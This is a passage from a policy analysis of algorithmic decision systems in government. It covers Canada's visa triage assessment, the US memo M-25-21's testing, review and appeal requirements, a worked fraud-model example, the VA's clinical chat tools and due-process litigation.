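The immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications from abroad by complexity. The model automatically approves eligibility for some straightforward applications, though an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada. Only officers can refuse an application, and they do not see the model's rules or its analysis of the application. The department's assessment put the system in Level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact."

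Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared this assessment and the published peer review with what applicants write online. They collected 3,227 posts written between June 2021 and September 2025 on five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the posts in the three topics about temporary visas, about 5 percent of the total.

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, gave the system a favorable peer review. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, as transparent and endorsed retraining it every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. However, the review mainly examined the modeling rather than how officers decide. The department also has not published many of the documents behind its answers, including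 material on bias testing.

Applicants knew little about how the department judged them. They compared bank balances and asked whether a US visa would speed things up. One person described a friend who had been refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. The researchers describe three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience:

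- **Knowledge:** the department and its reviewers can interpret the model, but applicants have to guess the criteria.
- **Place:** the assessment presents one uniform process, while applicants believe that nationality and the visa office matter.
- **Time:** the assessment treats the effects as moderate and reversible, but a delay can cost someone a job or keep parents away from the birth of a grandchild.

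These findings are better evidence about the official documents than about the model. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and the researchers do not treat them as one. An applicant can't tell whether a long wait came from the model, a staff shortage or a security check. The study does not compare waiting times with and without triage, so it doesn't show that the model made anyone worse off.

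The criticism of the questionnaire about time is still fair. Automatic approval helps people with simple applications, while everyone else waits for an officer. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on whether being left out of a system's use could harm people, which may prompt departments to consider that wait. However, the questions on duration and reversibility cover the effects of the decision, not the wait for it.

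### A score or an official's judgment

Canada's method is more consistent than the American one in that the same answers always produce the same level, whereas two US offices labeled the PATTERN prison tool differently. But Canadian departments still have to decide whether an effect on rights is "moderate" or "high," terms the questions do not define. The Secretariat could measure how much this affects the results by having two teams assess the same system separately.

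The weights also allow low scores for technology and data to offset very serious effects on people. Data questions are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, and no points elsewhere, would get 60 of 169 points, or 36 percent, and be placed in Level II. Real systems would score some points in other areas too. M-25-21 has no such offsetting. Canada could limit it by putting any system with a "very high" effect on rights or health in at least Level III.

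Officials can game both methods. A US official can argue that a score only informs the decision, while a Canadian department can choose the milder of two plausible answers. Canada's instructions make this easier, because a department that doesn't know an answer should select "the lowest score option." This is cautious on mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit, but on risk questions it lets a department get a lower score by not investigating a possible harm.

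Outsiders can check far more in Canada than in the US, where an agency can label a use "not high-impact" without giving a reason. Canadian departments publish their answers along with their scores. Das, Ahmed and colleagues complain that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation, but critics can dispute even a multiple-choice answer. The questionnaire is public, so anyone who thinks "little to no impact" is wrong for the visa system can enter a different answer and see whether the level changes. Outsiders would still need the documents that the department has not released to check whether the bias tests were any good.

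## Assessing and testing a system before and during use

M-25-21 requires agencies to test a high-impact system like the fraud model, assess its impact and monitor it, but sets no pass mark for any of these steps. An agency could therefore complete all of them for a model that is wrong about most of the people it flags. A model can easily be wrong this often even when its error rates look low.

### What low error rates mean for a million claims

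Suppose the agency receives 1,000,000 claims a year and 1 percent of them are fraudulent. The model catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, about 15 percent, are correct. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest claims produces far more flags than a high detection rate on fraudulent ones.

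Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. This model classifies 949,500 of the million claims correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, but a program that never flagged a claim would be 99 percent accurate.

The flags also create a lot of work. If an investigator spends 30 minutes on each file and has 1,500 hours a year for this work, she can read 3,000 files, and the agency needs about 20 investigators. A team that can handle 200 files a week would take more than five years to read one year's flags. Three investigators could read them all at four minutes per file, but they would have little time to find the letter that explains a change of address.

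### Choosing the threshold

The agency can flag fewer claims by raising the score at which the model flags a claim. In the table below, the figures for 0.60 are those used above, and the other two rows are invented to show a typical pattern.

| Threshold | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15% |
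| 0.80 | 7,000 | 9,900 | 16,900 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 1,980 | 6,980 | 72% |

The woman who moved house had a score of 0.87, so the model would leave her alone only at a threshold of 0.95.

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 catches another 2,000 fraudulent claims and flags another 39,600 honest ones, about 20 for each additional fraud. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. Most honest claimants will never notice if payments continue while an investigator reads the file, but some will miss their rent if payments stop until someone has read it.

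The lower threshold can still save the agency money. If each review costs $50 and each fraud the investigators stop saves $2,000, the additional 41,600 reviews cost $2.08 million and save $4 million. The agency gains $1.92 million, or about $48 for each additional honest person flagged. If a suspended payment costs an honest claimant more than that on average, in late fees or a bounced check, the lower threshold does more harm than good.

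### Testing before deployment

Vought's memorandum requires tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and plans for reducing the risks. For the fraud model, the test should therefore contain roughly the same mix of claims as the real caseload, or the agency should adjust the results for the difference.

Test results can be very misleading if the share of fraudulent claims in the test differs from the share in real use. Suppose the developer tests a model on 1,000 fraudulent claims and 1,000 honest ones. The model flags 900 of the fraudulent claims and 50 of the honest ones, so about 95 percent of its flags are correct. If only 1 percent of real claims are fraudulent, a model with the same error rates will be right in only about 15 percent of its flags.

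The test also has to be large enough. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about 10 frauds. If the model caught nine of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. With 500 frauds in the sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. A random sample would need about 50,000 claims to include that many, so it takes less work to add known frauds and then weight the results to match the actual fraud rate of 1 percent.

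However, the known frauds are only those that investigators found. If they have mostly investigated people who change their bank details, a model that flags such people will do well on the test but may miss other kinds of fraud. To avoid this, the agency could choose some claims at random and investigate them fully, whatever their scores. It should also test the model on claims made later than those in its training data, since fraudsters change their methods.

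A trial run on incoming claims is a good final test. The model scores each claim, but investigators don't see the scores and no payment depends on them. After a few months, staff can compare the scores with what investigators found on their own. The agency should also test its existing method on the same claims, because a model that catches 90 percent of fraud is less impressive if a simple checklist catches 85 percent.

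### Error rates for different groups

An overall false-flag rate of 5 percent can conceal large differences. Suppose 100,000 of the honest claimants moved house in the past year:

| Honest claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved in the past year | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| Did not move | 890,000 | 29,500 | 3.3% |
| All | 990,000 | 49,500 | 5% |

People who moved make up about a tenth of honest claimants but receive 40 percent of the false flags. If people with a certain disability have to move more often, for instance to live near a hospital, the model could put them at a disadvantage even if it contains no data on disability.

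Staff also have to decide which rates to compare. Suppose the model has the same error rates in two regions, but 0.5 percent of claims are fraudulent in one and 2 percent in the other. About 8 percent of flags would be correct in the region with less fraud, and about 27 percent in the region with more. The agency could bring those two percentages closer only by making the error rates unequal. For a fraud model, the false-flag rate among honest claimants seems the best rate to compare, because it measures an innocent person's chance of coming under suspicion.

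M-25-21 doesn't expressly require error rates by group. The impact assessment must describe what the data contain about legally protected classes, when applicable, and any plans to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination. An agency could meet both requirements in prose without calculating error rates.

### The seven parts of the impact assessment

Under M-25-21, the impact assessment has seven parts, and the agency must update it periodically. The last column gives suggested examples of good evidence for the fraud model.

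| Part | What M-25-21 requires | Good evidence for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | Intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes | Frauds caught and honest people flagged, next to the same figures for the current method |
| Data and capability | A summary of the data, how staff collected and prepared them, and whether they suit the purpose | Which past cases trained the model, and who had chosen those cases for investigation |
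| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, of using or not using the AI | How many honest people lose payments and for how long, with false-flag rates by group |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and procedures for significant modifications | A fixed date, plus triggers such as a new threshold |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Investigators' time on honest claims as well as the license fee |
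| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who was not involved in development | The reviewer's own test results, with a written reply to each comment |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person who accepts the risk | The version, threshold and conditions that the signature covers |

The agency must also consider the effects of not using the AI, which is sensible because fraud takes money from programs that honest people need. But M-25-21 lets the agency support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis," so it could write a paragraph about program integrity instead of providing figures.

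Another problem is that M-25-21 separates costs from impacts, and no part of the assessment requires anyone to weigh them against each other. The $1.92 million gain from the lower threshold would appear under costs, while the 39,600 additional honest people flagged would appear under impacts, if at all. A careful author would put both figures in the same table, for at least two thresholds, so that the official who signs can see the alternative.

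M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the assessment, so the public has to rely on the short and sometimes blank answers in the inventory.

### Whether an internal reviewer is independent enough

M-25-21 bars anyone who helped develop the system from reviewing it, but it doesn't require the reviewer to know statistics, report to a different manager or repeat any test. It doesn't require anyone to answer the reviewer's comments either.

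Internal review is cheaper and faster than outside review. A reviewer from elsewhere in the agency knows the benefit rules and can probably get access to claimants' medical and bank records fairly easily. An outside expert would need a contract, security checks and time to learn the program. Agencies also have hundreds of high-impact uses, so outside review of every one would take a lot of work. M-25-21 directs agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk and to streamline approvals for similar uses.

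Delaying a model's approval can both harm and benefit the public. If an outside review held up the model for three months, about 2,250 fraudulent claims that it would have flagged at the 0.60 threshold might go through, but about 12,400 honest claimants would also avoid being flagged.

The main weakness of internal review is that the reviewer may depend on people who want the system. An analyst in the fraud division who didn't help build the model would qualify as a reviewer, even if the fraud director writes her performance appraisal. She might point out a missing table but hesitate to write that the model isn't ready. In Canada, outsiders can at least read the published review or summary and judge how closely the reviewer examined the system.

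An internal reviewer is probably independent enough for most systems if she reports to someone outside the program and has the data to rerun the main tests. An outside expert should also review the fraud model, because it could stop tens of thousands of payments. If stopping 9,000 frauds saves $18 million a year, a $100,000 review would cost less than 1 percent of the savings.

### Signing the risk acceptance

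M-25-21 requires only a signature, but the fraud director should know what she is agreeing to. At a threshold of 0.60, the model will flag about 49,500 honest people a year. Six investigators could read 18,000 of the 58,500 flagged files a year, leaving 40,500 unread. If payments stop while files wait for review, most of the people who go unpaid will be honest claimants whose files nobody has opened.

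At 0.80, the same six investigators can read all 16,900 files. The director gives up 2,000 of the frauds she could have flagged, which may hurt her if her superiors judge her by that number. She could still sign for 0.80 on conditions such as these:

- payments continue until an investigator has read the file;
- the approval covers this version of the model at this threshold, and it expires after a year;
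- staff suspend the model if the false-flag rate exceeds 2 percent overall or 4 percent in any group they measure.

Anyone can later check whether the agency kept to a record like this, whereas a signature under "residual risk: moderate" gives an auditor nothing to check. The director should also be free to refuse approval. If the project team announces a launch date before she sees the reviewer's comments, her decision is probably a formality.

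### Training the investigators

Agencies must provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can interpret the AI's output and act on it. The training must be specific to the system.

Investigators using the fraud model most need to know how often a flag is wrong. At the 0.80 threshold, 59 percent of the people flagged are honest. Because only 41 percent of claims scoring above 0.80 are fraudulent, the scores can't generally be read as probabilities, though investigators may assume that 0.87 means an 87 percent chance of fraud. The trainer should explain the score as a ranking and give the actual fraud rate for each range of scores.

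Attendance records are weak evidence that the training worked. A better test is to give each investigator 50 closed files, including some honest claims with high scores, and count how many of those high-scoring honest claims she clears. If she clears almost none, she is probably relying on the score. The agency should repeat the test when the model or the threshold changes, because an investigator who learned last year what a score of 0.87 meant may now misread it.

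### Monitoring after launch

M-25-21 requires testing and periodic human review of high-impact systems, "where feasible," to find harmful effects, unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or its data. The agency sets the frequency.

The number of flags is easy to track, but it can stay nearly constant while the flags become much less accurate. Suppose the fraud rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and the model's error rates at the 0.60 threshold don't change. Flags fall only 7 percent, from 58,500 to 54,250, but the share that are correct falls from 15 percent to 8 percent. The agency would notice this only if it recorded the outcome of each investigation.

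Missed fraud is harder to see because nobody investigates the 941,500 claims that the model did not flag. About one in 940 of them is fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one fraudulent claim on average, so finding none would mean little. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 11, and if that number rose to 20, the agency would have good reason to investigate. Staff can reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as long as they also check some claims with very low scores.

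These samples are also useful for retraining, because a new model trained only on previously flagged claims will learn little about the frauds that the old model missed. Successful appeals can also reveal false flags, though many people never appeal.

The agency has to reassess the model after a significant modification, which M-25-21 defines as a change that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. This includes changes in how the agency uses the model. If managers started automatically suspending payments for scores above 0.95, the software would be the same, but the earlier risk acceptance would no longer cover its use.

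### Testing a purchased system without its code

An agency that buys the fraud model may never see its code or training data. M-25-21 doesn't excuse it from testing. The agency must use other methods, such as querying the system and observing the outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining the results. For the fraud model, the work could go like this:

1. Staff collect several thousand closed claims that the vendor has never seen, and remove the outcomes.
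2. They submit the claims to the system as investigators will use it, then calculate the error rates themselves.
3. They submit some honest claims twice, changing one detail each time. If adding a recent move raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.70, the model relies heavily on moves.
4. They submit some identical claims several times, which matters most for language models because their answers can vary.
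5. They keep part of the test set unused for the next version.

If the vendor won't let staff query the system directly, they can send the vendor the claims without the outcomes and calculate the error rates from the scores it returns. M-25-21 encourages agencies to check that vendors do not train their systems on the test data, since that would make the systems appear to perform better than they do.

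These tests can reveal a good deal about how a system behaves, but they can miss a problem that arises only from a combination of details nobody tried. They also don't show whose cases were used to train the model. To find that out, the agency needs documents from the vendor, which may not have to supply them unless the contract requires it.

### Contract terms for testing

M-25-21 encourages agencies to document an AI product's known limitations and the origin of its training data, and to consider contract terms on performance monitoring. OMB issued M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI, on the same day as M-25-21. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes M-25-22 as a mix of required and recommended actions. Agencies must align their own AI policies with it, and should share what they learn about buying AI through an online repository that the General Services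 Administration (GSA) developed.

GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. None of the four systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because their policies didn't require it. An official who negotiated a good testing clause therefore had no routine way to share it, and other agencies could repeat mistakes she had learned to avoid. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting these lessons.

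The sample was too small to represent the whole government. GAO also analyzed 44 related contracts and agreements. Agencies signed the last of these in February 2025, two months before M-25-22, so the analysis can't show whether the memorandum has improved contract terms.

Two of the buying methods GAO describes are likely to make testing harder. Some agencies acquired AI because a vendor offered it, without specifying any AI requirements. An agency that never wrote down what the system had to achieve has no standard to test it against. Others buy AI as a continuing service rather than a product, so the vendor may be able to change the model after the agency tests it, unless the contract limits such changes.

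GSA's new contract clause deals with some of these problems. The agency issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its acquisition rules that it can use before formal rulemaking, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a commentary for private buyers, gives details of several of the terms:

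| What the agency needs | What the clause provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| To run its own tests | The right to run automated benchmarks on the system as deployed for its users | The contractor owes only "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| To learn of harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens performance or safeguards, or increases bias | Users may already have the changed model |
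| To compare a new version with the old | Access to both for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts" only, and weaker terms when another company controls the model |
| To see how the system reached an output | A summary of recorded steps and retrieved sources | Covers only what the system records, and may not reflect the model's actual reasoning |
| To stop using it | The right to suspend use at any time | The agency needs another way to do the work |

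The right to suspend use is stronger than in the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the performance problems, as Will reports. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Without this override, an agency could negotiate a right to test and then lose it to a standard click-through agreement.

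But the clause covers only products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would apply to a language model that summarizes claim files, but apparently not to the statistical model that scores them. The agency would have to negotiate similar rights for the scoring model. It should probably ask for notice before the vendor changes the model, rather than seven days after the vendor identifies a problem. If an update doubled the false-flag rate from 5 to 10 percent, the model would flag about 950 more honest people each week.

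Agencies may assess a language model for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as for bias, truthfulness and safety, but the quoted phrase is vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that she did not know exactly what it meant. Two officials testing a model could read the same answer and disagree about whether it fails. Agencies would do better to test for things they can define in advance, such as whether a summary omits a letter that is in the file.

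### Chat tools in veterans' medical care

Staff can start using AI for consequential work without any of these steps, as they did at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The department gives health workers two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. In January, its Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned of a possible risk to patients in a memorandum titled *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The OIG published its full findings in June as *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

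Two employees had built an application for sharing prompts, the instructions that users type into the tools. The inspectors found 135 prompts there and classified 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patient information. The department offered training and tips, but it did not centrally check the prompts or the resulting output. It also had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for patient care.

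The department had not classified either tool as high-impact, so it did not apply the minimum practices to them. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasized the user's responsibility. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that a clinician may copy into a medical record.

The department treated a similar product very differently. It was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. It classified the scribe as high-impact and applied safeguards covering all seven minimum practices, though the inspectors did not evaluate how well the department carried them out. The difference in treatment is hard to justify, because most of the clinical prompts for the chat tools were also for writing notes, and a doctor's duty to check the draft shouldn't be enough for VA GPT if it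 isn't enough for the scribe.

To indicate the risk, the inspectors cited a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation. It found a fabrication rate of 1.5 percent, and classed 44 percent of the fabrications as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. These are not error rates for the department's own tools. Staff write their own prompts, and the wording affects how often such errors occur, so the department would have to test the prompts its clinicians use.

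The department also did not monitor the tools. Its patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and the department could not identify which records AI had helped to write. A safety manager might record a wrong dose as a medication error without learning that a chat tool had drafted the note. The inspectors reported a risk but did not identify any patient harmed by the tools.

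The department's AI offices introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with its National Center for Patient Safety, whose staff could have helped. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that the center should be involved "even for awareness."

Department leaders said they had prioritized rapid access over safeguards they considered impractical. One cited guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level," which resembles the wording of M-25-21. That is a fair reading of part of the memorandum, which moves the decision to a lower-level official but still requires testing of high-impact uses. With the chat tools, the department in effect left the risk to each clinician, who cannot know how often the tool fails for others.

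Prompts can be tested quickly and cheaply. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to analyze interview transcripts and other evidence. They used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the original material. The department could likewise standardize and test prompts for a small set of common clinical tasks and direct staff to them.

After the January warning, the department gave the patient safety center a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee and began work on adding AI to the reporting system. The Under Secretary for Health, John Bartrum, agreed in principle with the recommendation to define permitted clinical uses and plan how to control the risks. He agreed fully with the other two recommendations, which were to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to include AI in patient safety programs. The department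 promised guidance on testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use.

Its target date for all three is April 2027, a year after agencies had to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses. The action plan describes no limit on clinical use in the meantime. Since the review, the department has also turned on web search in Copilot Chat, which was unavailable when the tool was reviewed. If the department had classified clinical use as high-impact, it would have had to consider whether this change was a significant modification that called for new tests.

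## Human review, notice and appeal

Even a well-tested fraud model can flag thousands of honest people a year, and someone has to distinguish them from the people committing fraud. An investigator can do this by reading each file before the agency stops a payment. A notice tells people that software flagged them and why, so they can send evidence the investigator never saw, such as proof that they moved house. If they appeal, another official reconsiders the agency's decision.

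People use "human in the loop" for both the investigator who reviews flagged claims and the official who hears appeals, but neither can replace the other. The investigator sees every flagged claim but may know only what is in the file. The appeals official can hear from the claimant directly, but only if she appeals, and by then she may have missed a month's rent. Without notice, she may not know what to contest.

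### What M-25-21 requires

Vought's memorandum calls for "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases," but it does not require a person to approve each decision. An agency could plausibly comply by having a supervisor check the weekly totals and switch the model off if they look wrong. Agencies must also provide a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices." For the fraud model, the fail-safe could be a rule that payments resume if nobody has read the file within ten days.

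The 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, was stricter than M-25-21. It required agencies to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, and to train operators to resist automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. M-25-21 still requires training but mentions neither automation bias nor a duty to identify such decisions.

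The memo requires agencies to give affected people "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate." It does not define "when appropriate" or make clear whether the phrase limits only the appeal or the human review as well. Some flexibility makes sense, since an agency could hardly offer a suspect an appeal while a criminal investigation is secret. But a manager could also decide that appeals are inappropriate because they are slow. It would be more reasonable to offer an appeal whenever AI contributed to an identifiable person's loss, unless the law prevents it.

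Under M-25-21, agencies may adapt an existing appeals process, and they should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on people who use it. The memo sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require that a new official conduct it or that payments continue in the meantime. Benefit laws often settle these points, so the memo matters most for decisions that have no established appeals process.

### Notice and opting out

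M-24-10 had two separate notice requirements, and M-25-21 has no general equivalent of either.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a service uses AI | Required where people interact with the service and the AI is likely to affect them | Only in pilots, to support an informed choice about taking part |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, with a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information on appealing | Not among the minimum practices |
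| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| If no appeal is possible | The agency must create another form of human oversight | No such provision |

M-24-10 exempted fraud detection from the opt-out and also let a Chief AI Officer waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. But the memo's requirement to notify people of adverse decisions expressly covered fraud, giving "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. The agency would therefore have had to tell the woman, as far as other law allowed, that its use of AI had led to the decision. Under M-25-21, it can send whatever letter her benefit program requires, which might mention suspected fraud but not the model.

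One argument for requiring less notice is that people may ignore AI notices if every government website carries one. Another is that a detailed explanation could help fraudsters avoid detection. Both arguments are stronger against a general notice than against one sent only to people the agency has harmed. The agency could tell the woman that it was concerned about her new address and bank account without revealing how much weight the model gives them.

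Losing that notice seems more serious than losing the opt-out, because people can't opt out if they don't know that software is scoring them. Agencies can still provide both. EU law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

### Experiments on human reviewers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) had 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits each answer 45 multiple-choice questions about food-benefit rules. Thirty-one answered without help. The other 94 saw a suggested answer to each question, made to look like a chatbot's, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

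Unaided caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 76 percent for those whose suggestions were at least 96 percent accurate. On the questions where the researchers could compare answers with and without a wrong suggestion, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 38 percent to about 20 percent. The drop was largest on easy questions, which unaided caseworkers got right about 75 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion cut that by roughly two-thirds.

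The caseworkers also couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). Some rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 percent.

These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide who is eligible. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, so a specialist with a policy manual might do better. But an investigator with four minutes per file has little time to consult one.

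Rambjer's *Prediction versus Discretion* (2025) studies real decisions at Sweden's public employment service. An algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends support programs for those at the highest risk of staying unemployed. Caseworkers can depart from its recommendations. Because the booking system assigns caseworkers to jobseekers more or less at random, Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if the caseworkers had followed the algorithm.

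If programs go to the people who most need them, those left to search alone should find jobs fairly easily. Their employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. Only 20 percent of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure. Poor prediction does not seem to explain the whole gap, so some caseworkers may have had other goals. But overall employment was also lower where caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often.

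A trial in American child protection had a much better result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams could see a risk score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases and about 170 workers. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent without increasing the number of investigations. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and their notes suggest that the tool left them more time to consider what had recently changed in a family.

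This trial mainly shows that a score can help people, which doesn't mean that people correct a bad score. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the finding that workers improved on the algorithm comes from statistical estimates. Still, conditions favored good oversight because about five people discussed each case, knew what information the score used, and had details it lacked. A fraud investigator has a similar advantage over the model if they can phone the claimant, but not if they see only the score and a summary.

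Reviewers can also be too skeptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice at a rate of 3.9 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Such differences between groups are another reason for an agency to test its own reviewers before it cites their review to exempt a system from the high-impact safeguards.

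### Deference and selective agreement

A reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's advice even when the file contradicts it. Another reviewer may often reject the advice but accept whatever fits her expectations. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it can be harder to detect than automation bias.

Suppose an investigator distrusts people who move often. She reviews 200 claimants whom the model wrongly flagged, of whom 100 have moved and 100 have not. She clears 5 of the movers and 60 of the others. Her review has made the model's bias against movers worse, even though her overall reversal rate of about 33 percent looks reasonable. Telling her to trust the model less would not help much, because she already overrules it when she wants to. The agency would have to compare her reversal rates for movers and non-movers to detect the problem.

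In *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants in a study of 904 citizens in the Netherlands were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. They did not find this pattern among 1,345 Dutch civil servants. However, they tested the civil servants soon after a scandal in which the government had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials unusually careful.

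In a more recent experiment at the European Commission's research center, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. Participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases whether the AI was fair or biased, and they tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own views. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the Commission's summary, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair AI did reduce gender bias, so correcting the model may do more good than adding a reviewer.

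### The Agriculture Department and staff cuts

Human review also takes staff, and some agencies have lost many of theirs. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

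Rojas was discussing IT and security, not decisions about food benefits. He also set conditions, including minimal privileges for the agents, continuous monitoring and a good risk management framework. His statement is evidence of pressure on staff, but it does not show that the department has removed reviewers from decisions about the public.

Officials from other agencies at the same conference described different approaches. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building common infrastructure for applying its policies and data rules to AI, and the State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they may and may not use it. The measures at the last three agencies could prevent some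 errors, but none of them has a person review individual cases.

If an agency can't afford enough reviewers, it can have the system flag fewer people. Raising the fraud model's threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 would reduce the number of investigators needed from about 20 to three, if each file still got half an hour. The agency would miss 4,000 more frauds a year, but investigators could read every flagged person's file before payments were stopped.

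### When an agency cannot explain its decision

The Constitution requires the government to provide due process when it takes away a benefit to which someone is entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must receive notice of the reasons and a hearing before their payments end. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because the recipient could see the reasons and respond in writing first.

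Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the likely value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Test results are relevant to the risk of a wrong decision, so a lawyer could use the fraud model's high share of false flags to argue for a review before payments stop.

Idaho's Medicaid program used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented about 4,000 people in *K.W. v. Armstrong* and obtained the formula through the court. According to the ACLU, the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps before building the formula. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated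 due process.

Disclosure alone would not have fixed this, because a family could have received a perfect explanation of an unreliable formula. An appeal could have corrected that family's budget, but everyone who did not appeal would still have had a budget set by the same formula.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to recommend how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then gave that task to an algorithm. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain why. Litigation later revealed that the software had mishandled both diabetes and cerebral palsy. Someone appealing alone would probably not have found those errors, because each person could see only their own result.

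In the main Arkansas ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, state courts stopped the use of the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice when it adopted the rule. An agency can fix that by publishing the rule and taking comments, without changing the algorithm. People often cite the case together with the Idaho ruling, but the Idaho ruling rested on constitutional due process and went further. It barred the state from using the tool until it was reliable enough, however openly the state had adopted it.

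### Records that an appeal needs

An appeals official can't reconstruct a decision from a score of 0.87. For the fraud model, she would need:

- the data about the claimant that the model used, as they stood on the day;
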